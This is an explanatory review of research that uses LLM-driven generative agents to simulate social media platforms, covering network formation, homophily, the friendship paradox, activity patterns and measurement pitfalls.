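# Simulating social media platforms with generative agents

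## How a simulated social media platform works

A simulated social media platform is a computer program that imitates a site such as X, Bluesky or Reddit and populates it with artificial users. The program stores posts, counts likes and records who follows whom. For each user in turn, it sends a large language model a description of a person and a few posts, and the model returns whether to post, repost, follow somebody or do nothing. Researchers call these users generative agents. Papers use several names for this set-up, including generative social simulation and generative agent-based modelling; "platform simulation" covers them all. Some simulations have a few dozen agents, while the simulator OASIS runs up to a million.

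Researchers use these programs to study how a network of people would develop if a site worked differently, for instance if it hid follower counts or showed posts in chronological order. It is hard to know whether results about agents also hold for people. Words such as "read", "like" and "choose" are shorthand when applied to agents. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) compares its agents to animated Disney characters, which can be believable without having agency.

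### Why researchers simulate platforms

Nobody can rerun last year's election campaign on a live platform with the same users and a different feed (the list of posts a user sees). *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) bases much of its case for simulation on this point. Most studies of platforms use observational data, which cannot show how a debate would have gone under another algorithm or interface. A platform's owner can experiment on its users, but outsiders seldom can. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) adds that live experiments may harm participants and face ethical, legal and practical obstacles.

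Outsiders have also lost much of their access to data from real platforms. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A UK taskforce report, whose lead author was Boutopoulou, found that these losses make it harder to study online harms and to check whether remedies work (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). European law gives vetted researchers a route to data that platforms do not publish, but the route is slow. As of September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data, according to notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

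Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Y Social*, cite shrinking access to platform data as one reason for building their simulator, but acknowledge that it cannot replace studies of real data. Researchers need data from real networks to check whether a simulated one resembles them, so the loss of access that makes simulation attractive also makes it harder to check.

### From rules to language models

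Social simulation is much older than language models. Since the 1960s, researchers have written agent-based models, in which a simulated person is often just a few numbers and a rule. In a "bounded confidence" model, for example, each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and moves toward another person's opinion only if the difference between them is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, people at 0.40 and 0.50 who meet may both move to 0.45, while people at 0.40 and 0.70 stay where they are. Over thousands of meetings, this rule can split a population into camps, and the cause is easy to trace because the threshold is set in one line of code.

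Models that represent an opinion as a number, such as 0.40, don't include the wording of posts, so their agents can't misread a joke or take offence at a headline. Larooij and Törnberg object that simple decision rules leave out reasoning, interpretation and dialogue, which matter a great deal in political talk. A generative agent uses a language model instead of these rules. The model's prompt contains a persona (a description of the agent, such as its age, party and interests) and an actual post, and the model answers in words.

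Replacing explicit rules with a language model makes the results harder to interpret. In a rule-based model, the modeller builds in homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar others, and chooses its strength. When generative agents follow members of their own party, no line of code requires them to, so the result can look like a discovery. But it may equally be a pattern the language model learned in training, and the code contains no threshold to inspect. Simulations with generative agents are also slow. Larooij and Törnberg needed several hours for each run of 500 agents over 10,000 steps, which limited how many variations they could try.

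Park and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the method in a virtual town rather than on a social media site. They put 25 agents into Smallville, a sandbox similar to the game The Sims, and used ChatGPT to generate their behaviour over two days of game time. Each agent began as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, was described as a pharmacy shopkeeper with a wife, a son and opinions about his neighbours. A log called the memory stream then recorded in plain sentences what each agent did and saw.

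The log soon grew too long to fit in a prompt, so a formula picked the entries to include. It added three scores (recency, importance and relevance), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last used the memory, which left about 0.89 after a day. The model rated each memory's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measured how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the model also condensed recent entries into general conclusions. It drew up plans too, and the conclusions and plans were added to the log.

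One agent, Isabella, started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it and five of the twelve she had invited came, although nobody had scripted the invitations. In a separate test, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability. The full design ranked above versions without reflection, without planning and without any memory. In this kind of test, called an ablation, researchers remove a component and run the experiment again to see what that component caused. The judges rated believability, however, and a believable simulation can still be inaccurate, for example about how many guests attend a party.

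### One turn, step by step

Rossetti and colleagues built Y, a full-featured simulator of a social media platform. A server stores posts and social ties and carries out actions, a language model makes the agents' choices and writes their text, and a client program passes messages between the two. In the demonstration run, the population grew from 1,000 to 2,000 agents over 100 simulated days, in hourly rounds.

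A turn begins when the program activates an agent. Every hour, Y's client draws a random sample of the population, with the sample size depending on the time of day, and each agent in the sample takes up to three actions. Rossetti and colleagues fitted this daily rhythm to a year of activity on Bluesky. Their default program gives every agent the same chance of a turn within any one hour, so the rhythm is realistic for the population as a whole but doesn't vary between individuals. Larooij and Törnberg's simpler platform picks one user at random at each step. An agent's activity level, meaning how often it gets a turn or chooses to act, therefore partly reflects the simulator's settings. Some simulators also give agents a participation style, which is an instruction to lurk, reshare or post.

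Next, the program assembles the feed. Y offers five methods: a random selection, the newest posts first, recent posts ranked by likes and dislikes, recent posts from accounts the agent follows, and a mix of the last two. Larooij and Törnberg show each agent ten posts, five from accounts the agent follows and five popular ones from strangers. Y can assign a different method to each agent, so a researcher can give half the population one feed and half another.

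Then the client writes the prompt. In Y, the prompt opens with the persona: age, political leaning, interests, education, and a high or low value on each of five personality traits. The opening also tells the model not to refuse and limits the text to 200 characters. The prompt in *PolicySim* (2026), which describes a sandbox for testing platform policies, combines the simulation's topic, the latest news, a review of the agent's memory, one recommended message, and a line stating whether the agent already follows the sender.

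The prompt then gives the agent a menu of actions. In *PolicySim*, the menu includes doing nothing, posting and retweeting, and the model must reply in a fixed format that the program can parse. *DynamiX* (2025), on a simulator of large, changing networks, describes a menu of posting, retweeting, replying, following and unfollowing. The menu's wording can influence which action the agent chooses. In *DynamiX*, the entry for following mentions respect, love and care as reasons, while the entry for unfollowing gives none. The menu itself therefore gives an agent more reasons to follow accounts than to unfollow them.

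Y reverses part of this order, with the model picking an action before the client fetches the post to comment on or react to. The prompt for picking an action asks the model to choose a word "randomly" from a list. Rossetti and colleagues present this as leaving the choice to the agent, unlike older simulations, which drew actions from a fixed probability distribution. But the prompt doesn't ask what the persona would do, so the mix of posts and comments may reflect how a language model imitates randomness more than it reflects the personas.

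Finally, the platform updates its records. If the agent posts, the server stores the text. If it reacts to someone else's post with a like, dislike, comment or repost, the server logs the reaction and updates the post's totals. When an agent in Y reads a post, the model is asked whether it likes the text and answers yes, no or neutral. Depending on the answer, the client then asks whether the agent wants to follow or unfollow the author. These choices change the follow network, a directed graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A follows B. Following someone adds an arrow, and unfollowing them deletes it. Dropping one tie and forming another is called rewiring.

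### How single choices grow into a network

Each turn changes the records that the program uses to build the next turn's feeds. Suppose Ana follows Ben, and Ben reposts something by Carla. Ana sees the post, likes it and follows Carla. Carla's posts then appear regularly in Ana's feed. The platform in *SimSpark* (2025) always shows an agent the posts of accounts it follows, but shows posts from other accounts only if they pass a relevance threshold. When Ana reposts Carla, Ana's followers see Carla's post too, and some of them follow Carla. Dan may write equally good posts, but if nobody reposts them in the first few rounds, few agents get the chance to follow him.

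Carla became prominent without anyone planning it, through a sequence of small choices by agents that each saw only their own feed. Larooij and Törnberg put this loop at the centre of their explanation of how social networks form, in which reposting both spreads content and builds the follower network, because users meet new accounts through the accounts they already follow. If the feed also favours posts with many reposts, Carla's lead brings her attention from strangers too. This pattern, in which accounts with many followers gain new ones faster, is called preferential attachment.

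A simulator's rules can also concentrate connections on a few accounts. Y has a separate follow action that does not use the language model. A recommender scores possible contacts, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one contact. In the setting Rossetti and colleagues used for their demonstration, the score is the agent's number of connections multiplied by the candidate's. For an agent with five connections, a candidate with 90 scores 450 and a candidate with 10 scores 50. This rule favours accounts that already have many connections, whatever the personas contain, so the resulting celebrities should not be attributed to the agents' judgement.

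Follows are only one kind of tie. A follow lasts until somebody cancels it, and it affects what the follower will see. A reply or a repost is a single event, so a network of replies depends on the period over which the researcher collects them. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) starts from a real network of such interactions, lets a copy evolve under a generative model and compares the simulated course with the observed one. Park and colleagues asked each agent whether it knew of each other agent, and counted a tie when both said yes. Because studies define ties differently, their findings about "the network" can differ without contradicting each other.

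### Measuring the network

The most common measure of political separation is the E–I index. It takes the ties between groups (external), subtracts the ties within groups (internal) and divides by all ties:

E–I index = (external − internal) / (external + internal)

The index runs from −1, where every tie stays inside a group, to +1, where every tie crosses between groups. With 8 cross-party ties and 92 same-party ties, it is (8 − 92) / 100 = −0.84. Many readers will find the share of ties that cross easier to picture. That share is (1 + index) / 2, or 8% here.

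Ties formed at random give an index of zero only when the groups are the same size. If 70% of users belong to one party and 30% to the other, 42% of random ties would cross party lines, and the index would be −0.16 even without homophily. The index also depends on which network is measured. If Ana, a Democrat, follows 19 Democrats and one Republican but sends 15 of her 20 replies to Republicans she is arguing with, her index is −0.90 for follows and +0.50 for replies.

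Researchers measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account holds everything. For example, if five users have 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 followers, three pairs of users differ by 1, three by 9, one by 8 and three by 0, so the differences add up to 38. Dividing that sum by the number of users times the total number of followers, 5 × 10, gives 0.76.

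The maximum Gini coefficient is lower in small populations. If one of the five users had all ten followers, the coefficient would be 0.80, the highest value possible for five users. The coefficient also tends to be high when reposts are scarce. If 100 posts share ten reposts and no post gets more than one, it is already 0.90. A high value for reposts may therefore mean that a few posts went viral, or only that most posts got none. The maximum and average number of reposts per post help distinguish these cases.

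Reciprocity is the share of directed ties that are returned. If a network has ten follows and six of them form three mutual pairs, its reciprocity is 0.6. Clustering measures how often a user's contacts are connected to each other. If Ana has four contacts, and three of the six possible pairs among them have a tie, her clustering is 0.5. The network's clustering is usually the average over all users. Studies often ignore the direction of follows when they compute clustering.

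Neither number means much without the density, which is the share of possible ties that exist. If ties were placed at random, clustering would roughly equal the density. In a network of 1,000 users with 20 contacts each, the density is 0.02, so a clustering of 0.30 is far above chance, though it could be below chance in a small, dense network. Smallville's 25 agents could form 300 pairs, and over two days the density of mutual acquaintance rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to about 222. Almost any measure of closeness would be high in a network that dense.

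### Three sources of any result

A simulation's numerical results can come from the platform's rules, the agents' prompts or the model's own habits, and it is hard to tell which produced a given result. The rules determine who gets a turn, what the feed shows and which accounts the site recommends. The prompts include the personas and the wording of the menu of actions. The model's habits come from its training and are present whatever the prompt contains.

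The agents in Smallville were formal with close family and too cooperative with everyone, which Park and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an obliging assistant. One agent, Isabella, rarely said no to suggestions for her party, even when they did not fit her character, such as a networking event. Over time she took on other agents' interests as her own. Barolo reports that agents in simulated social media also often drift toward consensus on topics that real users keep arguing about, and that instruction-tuned models lean left politically. In a study of polarisation, such agents could hide the effect that the researcher is looking for.

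Designers can write prompts that counter these habits, but the prompts then affect the results. Y instructs commenting agents to avoid excessive politeness and allows them to be "controversial and provocative". Rossetti and colleagues found plenty of anger, disapproval and disappointment in the output, though curiosity and approval were more common, and took this as a sign that the agents were using their profiles. But the instructions could explain this too, since every commenting agent received them regardless of its profile. The language model also labelled the emotions, so its habits affect the measurement as well as the output.

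The demonstration run cannot distinguish between these explanations because every agent had the same Llama 3 model, type of feed and follow recommender. Rossetti and colleagues designed the run to show what data Y generates. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to vary the feed, the prompt or the language model while holding the other two fixed, for example by removing one sentence from the prompt.

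## Whom agents choose to follow

The simplest simulations of a social network have no posts and no feed. Agents join one at a time and choose whom to connect with, so only the growth rule, the prompt and the language model can shape the resulting network.

### Friend counts and hubs

*Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. At each step, a program adds one agent to the network and sends GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, a list of every agent already there. The list gives each agent's random three-character name and current number of friends. The program prompts the model to choose a fixed number of names from the list, and the new agent becomes friends with those agents. Each agent chooses only once, when it joins, and friendships run both ways.

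The agents see only how many friends each existing account has, which is the same information that newcomers use in the Barabási–Albert model, a standard 1999 model of preferential attachment. In that model, a newcomer picks an existing account with probability proportional to its number of friends. For example, if five accounts form a star, the centre has four friends and the other accounts have one each. The counts add up to eight, so the newcomer picks the centre with probability 4/8, or 50%. A more general version raises each count to a power μ. If μ is 0, popularity is irrelevant and the centre's chance is 20%. If μ is 2, its chance is 16/20, or 80%, and in a growing network a few hubs soon have almost all the connections.

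When μ is 1, the number of friends per account comes to follow a power law, in which the share of accounts with k friends is proportional to k^−α for some exponent α. If α is 2 and 1,000 accounts have 10 friends, about 250 have 20 and about 10 have 100. In a network with random ties, accounts with ten times the typical number of friends practically never occur. Physicists call a network whose friend counts follow a power law "scale-free", and the many accounts with far more friends than is typical are its "heavy tail".

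The first run did not produce a power law. A handful of agents collected nearly all the links, a more extreme concentration than real platforms show. De Marzo and colleagues then hid the friend counts, expecting a random network, and got a broad distribution that looked more like a real platform than the first run had. But the popular agents were not the oldest ones, as preferential attachment would predict. GPT-3.5 turned out to prefer certain strings of letters, so agents with lucky names became popular. To remove this effect, De Marzo and colleagues reshuffled the names at every step while the program kept track of each agent's real ties. The four combinations gave four different networks:

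| | Friend counts shown | Friend counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names fixed | A few hubs hold nearly all links | Broad distribution, driven by favoured names |
| Names reshuffled at each step | Power law, with older agents more popular | Narrow distribution, as in a random network |

The bottom row is the evidence for preferential attachment. With names neutralised, showing the counts clearly turned a random network into one with hubs. De Marzo and colleagues grew this version to 2,500 agents and estimated α at 1.93 ± 0.12, close to the value of about 2 that other researchers had measured on Twitter. They also found that an agent's chance of a new link rose roughly linearly with its friend count, as μ = 1 implies. The two findings don't fully agree, because the Barabási–Albert rule with μ = 1 gives an exponent of 3 in large networks. A few thousand agents may be too few to settle the exact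 rule.

### The same test without friend counts

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, argue that many simulations with language models find social phenomena because of how researchers set them up. PIMMUR stands for their six requirements: distinct profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the prompt, agents' unawareness of the hypothesis, and realism. They re-ran five published experiments under these rules, including De Marzo and colleagues' network experiment. They objected that the original's agents differed only in name and friend count, that a language model could easily recognise the Barabási–Albert set-up from the instructions, and that people seldom know exactly how many friends somebody has. The last objection applies less to social media sites, which usually display follower counts.

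In the re-run, each agent had a personality and a short life story, and the prompt described a dinner reception. Each newcomer held a four-turn conversation with every agent already present and wrote a one-sentence impression of each. It then chose up to three friends based only on these impressions. A run with 300 agents requires 44,850 conversations, so Zhou and colleagues stopped at that size and repeated the run five times.

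In some of the other re-runs the original effect shrank. For example, fewer agents came to believe fake news. But the network kept its heavy tail. Zhou and colleagues first checked for this by fitting straight lines to a logarithmic plot, a rough method that can make many distributions look like power laws. In a later revision they estimated the exponents by maximum likelihood and tested the fit against synthetic data. The exponents for the two designs were 1.898 and 2.132. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few agents the test could have detected only a large one.

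Agents who never saw a friend count also produced a heavy tail, so a heavy tail does not show that agents follow visible popularity. A plausible cause is shared preferences. All the newcomers ran on the same language model, and if the model tends to rate the same few characters as friendly or interesting, those characters collect friends from everyone. De Marzo and colleagues had already seen a crude version of this effect with names. Their claim about friend counts rests on the comparison between showing and hiding them, which the re-run does not undermine. The similarity to Twitter's exponent is much weaker evidence, because several mechanisms can produce it.

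### The friendship paradox

Another well-known property of unequal networks is that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dan, who are not friends with each other. Ana has three friends and the others have one each, so the mean is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, and three of the four people have fewer friends than their friends do. Ana's friends have an average of one friend, while the friends of Ben, Carla and Dan have an average of three, because Ana is their only friend. The mean of these four averages is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5.

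The gap between the two means follows from arithmetic. A friendship between people with a and b friends adds 2 to the sum of everyone's friend counts, and a/b + b/a to the sum of their friends' average friend counts. Since a/b + b/a equals 2 when a and b are equal and exceeds 2 otherwise, the friends' mean is higher in any network where at least one friendship joins people with different numbers of friends.

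Orlando, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generative Agent-Based Modeling Replicate the Friendship Paradox in Social Media Simulations?*, tested whether the paradox appears on a simulated platform with posts, feeds and follows. They built 100 agents from the posts of real Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 US election, and another 100 from a dataset about the QAnon conspiracy theory. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, inferred each user's personality from the posts and then made the agent's choices. Agents could post, reshare, like, dislike, comment or do nothing. In a separate step, the program suggested ten accounts whose posts most resembled the agent's own, and the agent decided whether to follow them. Agents could not unfollow anyone. Each run ended once the agents had produced 100 near-copies of earlier posts. Orlando and colleagues averaged the results of three runs per dataset.

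On average, 86.33% of the election agents and 82.33% of the QAnon agents had fewer followers than the accounts they followed, and similar majorities received fewer reshares. But in the election runs, only 35.33% of agents posted less than the accounts they followed. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents prefer to follow more active and more influential accounts, but the election data support only the preference for influential accounts.

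They also investigated which contacts were responsible. When they counted only the followed account each agent interacted with most, 72.33% of the election agents experienced the paradox. The share rose to 82.66% for the three most frequent contacts and 86.33% for all of them. Orlando and colleagues infer that infrequent contacts with very popular accounts drive the paradox, as earlier research had found on real networks. Infrequent contacts do add to the effect, but the most frequent contact alone accounts for most of it. Some of the rise would also be expected however often the agents interacted with the added accounts, because an average over more accounts is more likely to include a hub.

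The friendship paradox is an easy test of realism. The network that De Marzo and colleagues rejected as unrealistic, in which a few hubs held nearly all the links, would show it for almost every agent. Orlando and colleagues also did not run a version in which agents followed suggested accounts at random. As in Y, the recommender could have created some of the hubs, because an account whose posts resemble many other agents' posts appears in many lists of suggestions.

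### Agents' choices and people's choices

A more direct check is to give people and agents the same choice. Papachristou and Yuan (2025) did this in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, after testing several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on their own. In those earlier tests, every model linked to well-connected accounts more often than chance, and GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference. The models also favoured friends of friends and accounts that shared their location, hobby or even favourite colour. Colour mattered about as much as hobby, which resembles findings in psychology that people favour members of their own group even when the grouping is arbitrary.

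Papachristou and Yuan then used real networks: friendships at three American colleges, phone calls in Andorra and contacts within a company. They deleted one tie from a person's record, presented the former contact among other candidates, and had the model pick one. From many such choices they estimated three exponents in a formula for the chance of picking a candidate:

chance ∝ friends^a × similarity^b × shared contacts^c

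At Swarthmore College, the exponent a on friend count was 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Llama 3 70B, so doubling a candidate's friend count made it only 14% or 31% more likely to be chosen than an otherwise identical rival. At Caltech, the exponent b on similarity was 0.65 for GPT-3.5, 1.95 for GPT-4 and 2.43 for Llama 3 70B, so doubling the similarity multiplied the chance of being chosen by about 1.6, 3.9 and 5.4. De Marzo and colleagues found that doubling the friend count roughly doubled GPT-3.5's chance of choosing an account, but their prompt gave no other information to base the choice on. When the prompt also describes people and their mutual contacts, popularity has much less effect on GPT-3.5's choices.

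To compare the models with people, Papachristou and Yuan recruited 100 participants for a college scenario and 103 for a company scenario. Each participant picked one of three candidates, described by similarity, number of connections and number of shared contacts. The models received the same questions. The three factors had the same order of importance for people and models. Both tended to choose similar people as college friends and dissimilar people as company contacts. In the company data, the models' stated reasons were about career advancement, with subordinates choosing managers. The gap between human and model choice probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was usually below 0.10 and always below 0.32.

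The close match in the survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey described people with only three numbers, and people choosing friends at college don't see similarity scores. The agents' decisions were also far more alike than people's. As a network grows, follows spread out if people disagree about who is appealing, but agents with the same preferences may all pick the same account. The network can therefore become too concentrated even when the agents' average choices match people's.

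### Realistic shape, exaggerated politics

Researchers can also have a language model write out a whole network in one reply instead of growing it. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) compares this method, which it calls Global, with two others. In the Local method, the model plays one persona at a time and picks friends from a list of all the others. The Sequential method adds each candidate's existing friends to the list. Chang and colleagues sampled 50 personas to resemble the US population in gender, age, race, religion and party, generated 30 networks with each method, and compared them with eight real friendship networks, including networks of physicians, students and prisoners.

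The one-shot networks were the least realistic, although the model saw every persona at once. They had too few ties, too little clustering and no highly popular people. Local networks came close to the real ones on most measures but lacked the heavy tail of highly popular people, which appeared only in Sequential networks, where the model could see existing friendships. On average, Sequential networks matched the real ones better than classical mathematical models did, even when Chang and colleagues tuned those models to the real data. But the generated networks varied less from one to another than the real ones did.

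The agents' choices of friends were much less realistic. Cross-party friendships were 82% rarer than chance under the Local method and 66% rarer under the Sequential one. A 2016 study by Halberstam and Knight found them 47% rarer on Twitter, though its sample of politically engaged users probably overstated the divide. With two parties of equal size, these figures correspond to E–I indices of −0.82, −0.66 and −0.47. Chang and colleagues report results mainly for GPT-3.5 because it matched the structure of real networks best. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party friendships.

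Several checks point to the party label as the cause. When Chang and colleagues shuffled the personas' attributes so that party was no longer correlated with race or religion, the network still divided most along party lines. When they asked the model to explain each choice, it mentioned party in 86.7% of its reasons and religion, the next most common, in 43.0%. A model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of how it chose, but here they agree with the shuffling test.

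Adding hobbies did not help, because the model generated partisan ones. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, and "conservative politics" to 41.6% of Republicans and no Democrats. When personas had only interests and no demographic labels, politics was still the strongest divide, though weaker than before. By contrast, the model seemed to underestimate homophily by race and religion. A simulation of polarisation that gives each persona a party may therefore start with a deeper divide than the one it is meant to explain.

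### Plausible choices, unrealistic networks

All the experiments so far look mainly at networks built from lasting ties. Maintaining a network over time exposes other problems. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that agents that seem human individually still produce networks with isolated accounts and fragmented communities, and that giving the agents information about the surrounding network makes the result more realistic.

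Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, tested agents against two real email archives, one from 149 accounts at the energy company Enron and one from 1,104 accounts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Each agent received a persona and some real email history. Every three simulated hours it could reply, start a conversation or do nothing. As a minimum baseline, Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the contacts in the real network while keeping each account's number of contacts the same.

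The agents wrote plausible emails but did worse than the scrambled network on some measures. The error in reciprocity was 0.17 for the scrambled network, 0.28 for agents with one day of email history and 0.44 for agents with 32 days. More history brought the distribution of contacts closer to the real one but made reciprocity worse. Giving the agents detailed professional profiles did not fix the reciprocity error.

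Activity also collapsed over time because agents answered messages but rarely started new conversations. Miao and colleagues suggest that earlier simulations avoided this only because they gave agents a task or had a recommender supply new posts. So the feed may be what keeps agents active on a simulated platform. When Miao and colleagues had 10% of the email accounts send their real historical messages at set times, the collapse stopped, but the other agents wrote too much. Miao and colleagues tentatively attribute this to instruction tuning.

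Miao and colleagues reduced the excess by replacing the three-hour schedule with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes another more likely for a while. Every agent has a baseline rate for each hour of the week, estimated from its real emails, and its rate jumps after it acts and then decays. If the baseline is 0.1 actions per hour, the jump is 0.5 and the decay rate is 1 per hour, the rate is 0.6 just after an action, about 0.28 an hour later and about 0.12 after three hours. Although this changed only when agents got a turn, it also affected who connected to whom. Compared with the fixed schedule, it cut the error in reciprocity from 0.31 to 0.11 and the error in the weekend drop in activity from 0.55 to 0.05.

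Miao and colleagues also ran a Hawkes process without a language model. It reproduced daily rhythms and the overall shape of both networks better than the agents did. The agents better reproduced short sequences of two or three messages, including who answers whom and in what order.

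## How often agents act and what they choose to do

The email agents that Miao and colleagues tested gradually stopped sending messages, because they replied to others but rarely started conversations. Agents on simulated social media sites often do the opposite, posting repeatedly and seldom responding to anyone else. Many real users mainly read, which is known as lurking.

In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024), how much agents posted depended heavily on their feeds. Ferraro, Galli and colleagues built 100 agents from the posts of Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 US election, and ran them for ten rounds on a small open model with few built-in restrictions. In each round an agent could publish a post, reshare another agent's post or remain inactive. With a feed of randomly chosen posts, agents published original posts in about 90% of turns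 and reshared in about 8%. With a feed of posts close to their interests, original posts fell to 38.9%, reshares rose to 50.6%, and inactivity rose from about 2% to 10.5%. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that agents shown unrelated posts promoted their own ideas instead.

### Seven participation styles

La Gatta, Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *From Who They Are to How They Act*, attribute the uniform behaviour to personas, which describe who an agent is but not how it uses a platform. A prompt may describe a nurse who loves jazz without specifying whether she posts every day or only reads. The researchers therefore added a few sentences to each prompt describing one of seven participation styles, which they drew up from earlier research on types of users. The table summarises each instruction and what the agents did when they ran on Llama 3 70B, an open model.

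| Style | Instruction in brief | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent Observer | Watch and leave no trace, unless there is a strong outside trigger | Inactive in nearly all |
| Occasional Sharer | Stay mostly silent; reshare only what clearly fits your interests | Mostly inactive, with some reshares |
| Occasional Engager | Occasionally like, dislike or comment; do not post or reshare | Likes, dislikes and comments 76% |
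| Balanced Participant | Mix posts, reshares and occasional likes or comments | Posts 52%, reshares 47% |
| Content Amplifier | Reshare frequently; support others with likes or comments | Reshares 77%, likes, dislikes and comments 21% |
| Proactive Contributor | Lead with original posts; comment or like occasionally | Posts in nearly all |
| Interactive Enthusiast | Comment extensively; like and dislike regularly | Likes, dislikes and comments 87%, inactive 10% |

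The agents followed instructions about what kind of action to take much better than instructions about how often to act. Occasional Engagers were prompted to limit themselves to "minimal reactions", yet they liked, disliked or commented in 76% of their turns, only about ten percentage points less than the Interactive Enthusiasts. Proactive Contributors were allowed to comment occasionally but almost never did. The model seems to have picked out one main activity from each description and repeated it.

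La Gatta and colleagues also gave each agent an activity memory so that it could consider its recent behaviour. The memory has four counters, which track the number of turns since the agent last posted, reshared, interacted (liked, disliked or commented) or stayed inactive. After every turn, the program resets the counter for the chosen action to zero and adds one to the others. For example, an agent that starts at (0, 0, 0, 0), posts twice and then reshares moves through (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2, 2) to (1, 0, 3, 3). The program briefly summarises the counters in words in the next prompt and mentions any action that the agent has never taken. A Balanced Participant that has posted several times in a row can then switch to resharing.

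The counters record how recently an agent took each action, not how often. After ten turns, they would be (1, 0, 10, 10) both for an agent that alternated between posting and resharing and for one that reshared nine times and posted once, in the ninth turn. An agent told to keep a steady balance therefore cannot tell from the counters alone whether it has done so.

### With and without the styles

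The main experiment ran 980 agents for 25 rounds. La Gatta and colleagues took 140 personas from a public collection, 35 each for healthcare, technology, religion and music, and combined each persona with every style. They compared four configurations: the full design with interest-based feeds, the same design with random feeds, personas without styles, and personas with personality descriptions in place of styles. They repeated the simulations with a second open model, Gemma 3 27B.

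Without styles, the agents behaved almost identically. They published original posts in 83.7% of turns and liked, disliked or commented in 16.3%. Reshares averaged 0.004% of turns, or about one in the run's 24,500 turns, and inactivity was about as rare. With styles, posting fell to 25.3%, while reshares rose to 19.2% and inactivity to 30.0%. Likes, dislikes and comments rose to 25.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

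To measure the variety, La Gatta and colleagues sorted the agents with styles into five clusters by their mix of actions. They then assigned each of the 980 agents without a style to the nearest cluster. Of these, 904 went to the cluster of heavy posters, 58 to the cluster of agents that mainly liked and commented, and 18 to the Balanced Participants. None went to the clusters of passive agents or resharers.

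These results show that the styles change behaviour, but the new averages also depend on how many agents have each style. One seventh of the agents had each style. Proactive Contributors posted in nearly every turn and Balanced Participants in about half, so these two groups account for roughly 22 of the 25 percentage points of posting. Silent Observers account for about 14 of the 30 percentage points of inactivity. Because the mix of styles was chosen in advance, the simulation cannot explain why a real platform has a certain proportion of lurkers.

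Some of the difference between agents with and without styles may come from activity memory. La Gatta and colleagues describe the configuration without styles as the original framework, which had no activity memory, and they did not run the styles without the memory. The agents without styles also hardly ever reshared even though their feeds matched their interests, while Ferraro and colleagues' agents reshared half the time in that condition. The later experiment used a larger model, synthetic personas and a longer menu, and any of these could explain the gap. Generative agents therefore do not always avoid resharing.

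With Gemma 3, each style's main activity stayed the same, but agents reshared somewhat less and liked or commented somewhat more. La Gatta and colleagues conclude that the styles produce this pattern regardless of which model runs the agents. Two models are a small sample, but the agreement suggests that an explicit instruction can override much of a model's default behavior.

### Personality descriptions

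Many simulators, including Y, describe agents by the Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists have linked these traits to how people use social media, so a personality description might produce varied behaviour without direct instructions. La Gatta and colleagues tested ten descriptions, one for a high and one for a low level of each trait. Agents still spent nearly all their turns posting or doing nothing, and almost never reshared or commented. Some descriptions, such as low extraversion and high neuroticism, made agents inactive more often. Personality thus affected how often agents acted more than which actions they chose. This is plausible, since a word such as "reserved" bears on whether to speak up but not on whether to reshare or comment.

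Personality prompts can still alter other outcomes. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, varied the Big Five personality traits across societies of 100 agents that discussed contested political topics. In one typical run with highly agreeable agents, 98 ended on the same side of gun control, while a run with highly neurotic agents ended in a 51 to 49 split. The program gave every agent the same 40% chance of a turn in each round, so extraversion could influence only what an agent did with its turn, including whether it passed.

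Before his main runs, Bin Tareaf gave agents a 120-item personality questionnaire to check that the personality descriptions had taken effect. One model's scores followed the order of nine levels of agreeableness almost perfectly, but the highest and lowest levels differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and the model's behaviour hardly changed with personality. After seeing this case, Bin Tareaf added a rule excluding models whose extremes differed by less than one point. He also warns that a personality that shows up in a questionnaire may not last through a long interaction.

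### Reshare chains

A chain forms when one agent reshares a post and another reshares that reshare. La Gatta and colleagues had to change the platform to make this possible, because in the framework they started from, a reshare did not reach the followers of the agent who made it. In their version it does, and the followers can like it, comment on it or reshare it. Chains also depend on agents being willing to reshare.

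Reshare chains had an average length of 2.53 with interest-based feeds and 2.79 with random ones. A post with a single reshare counted as a chain of length 2, a reshare of that reshare as length 3, and so on.

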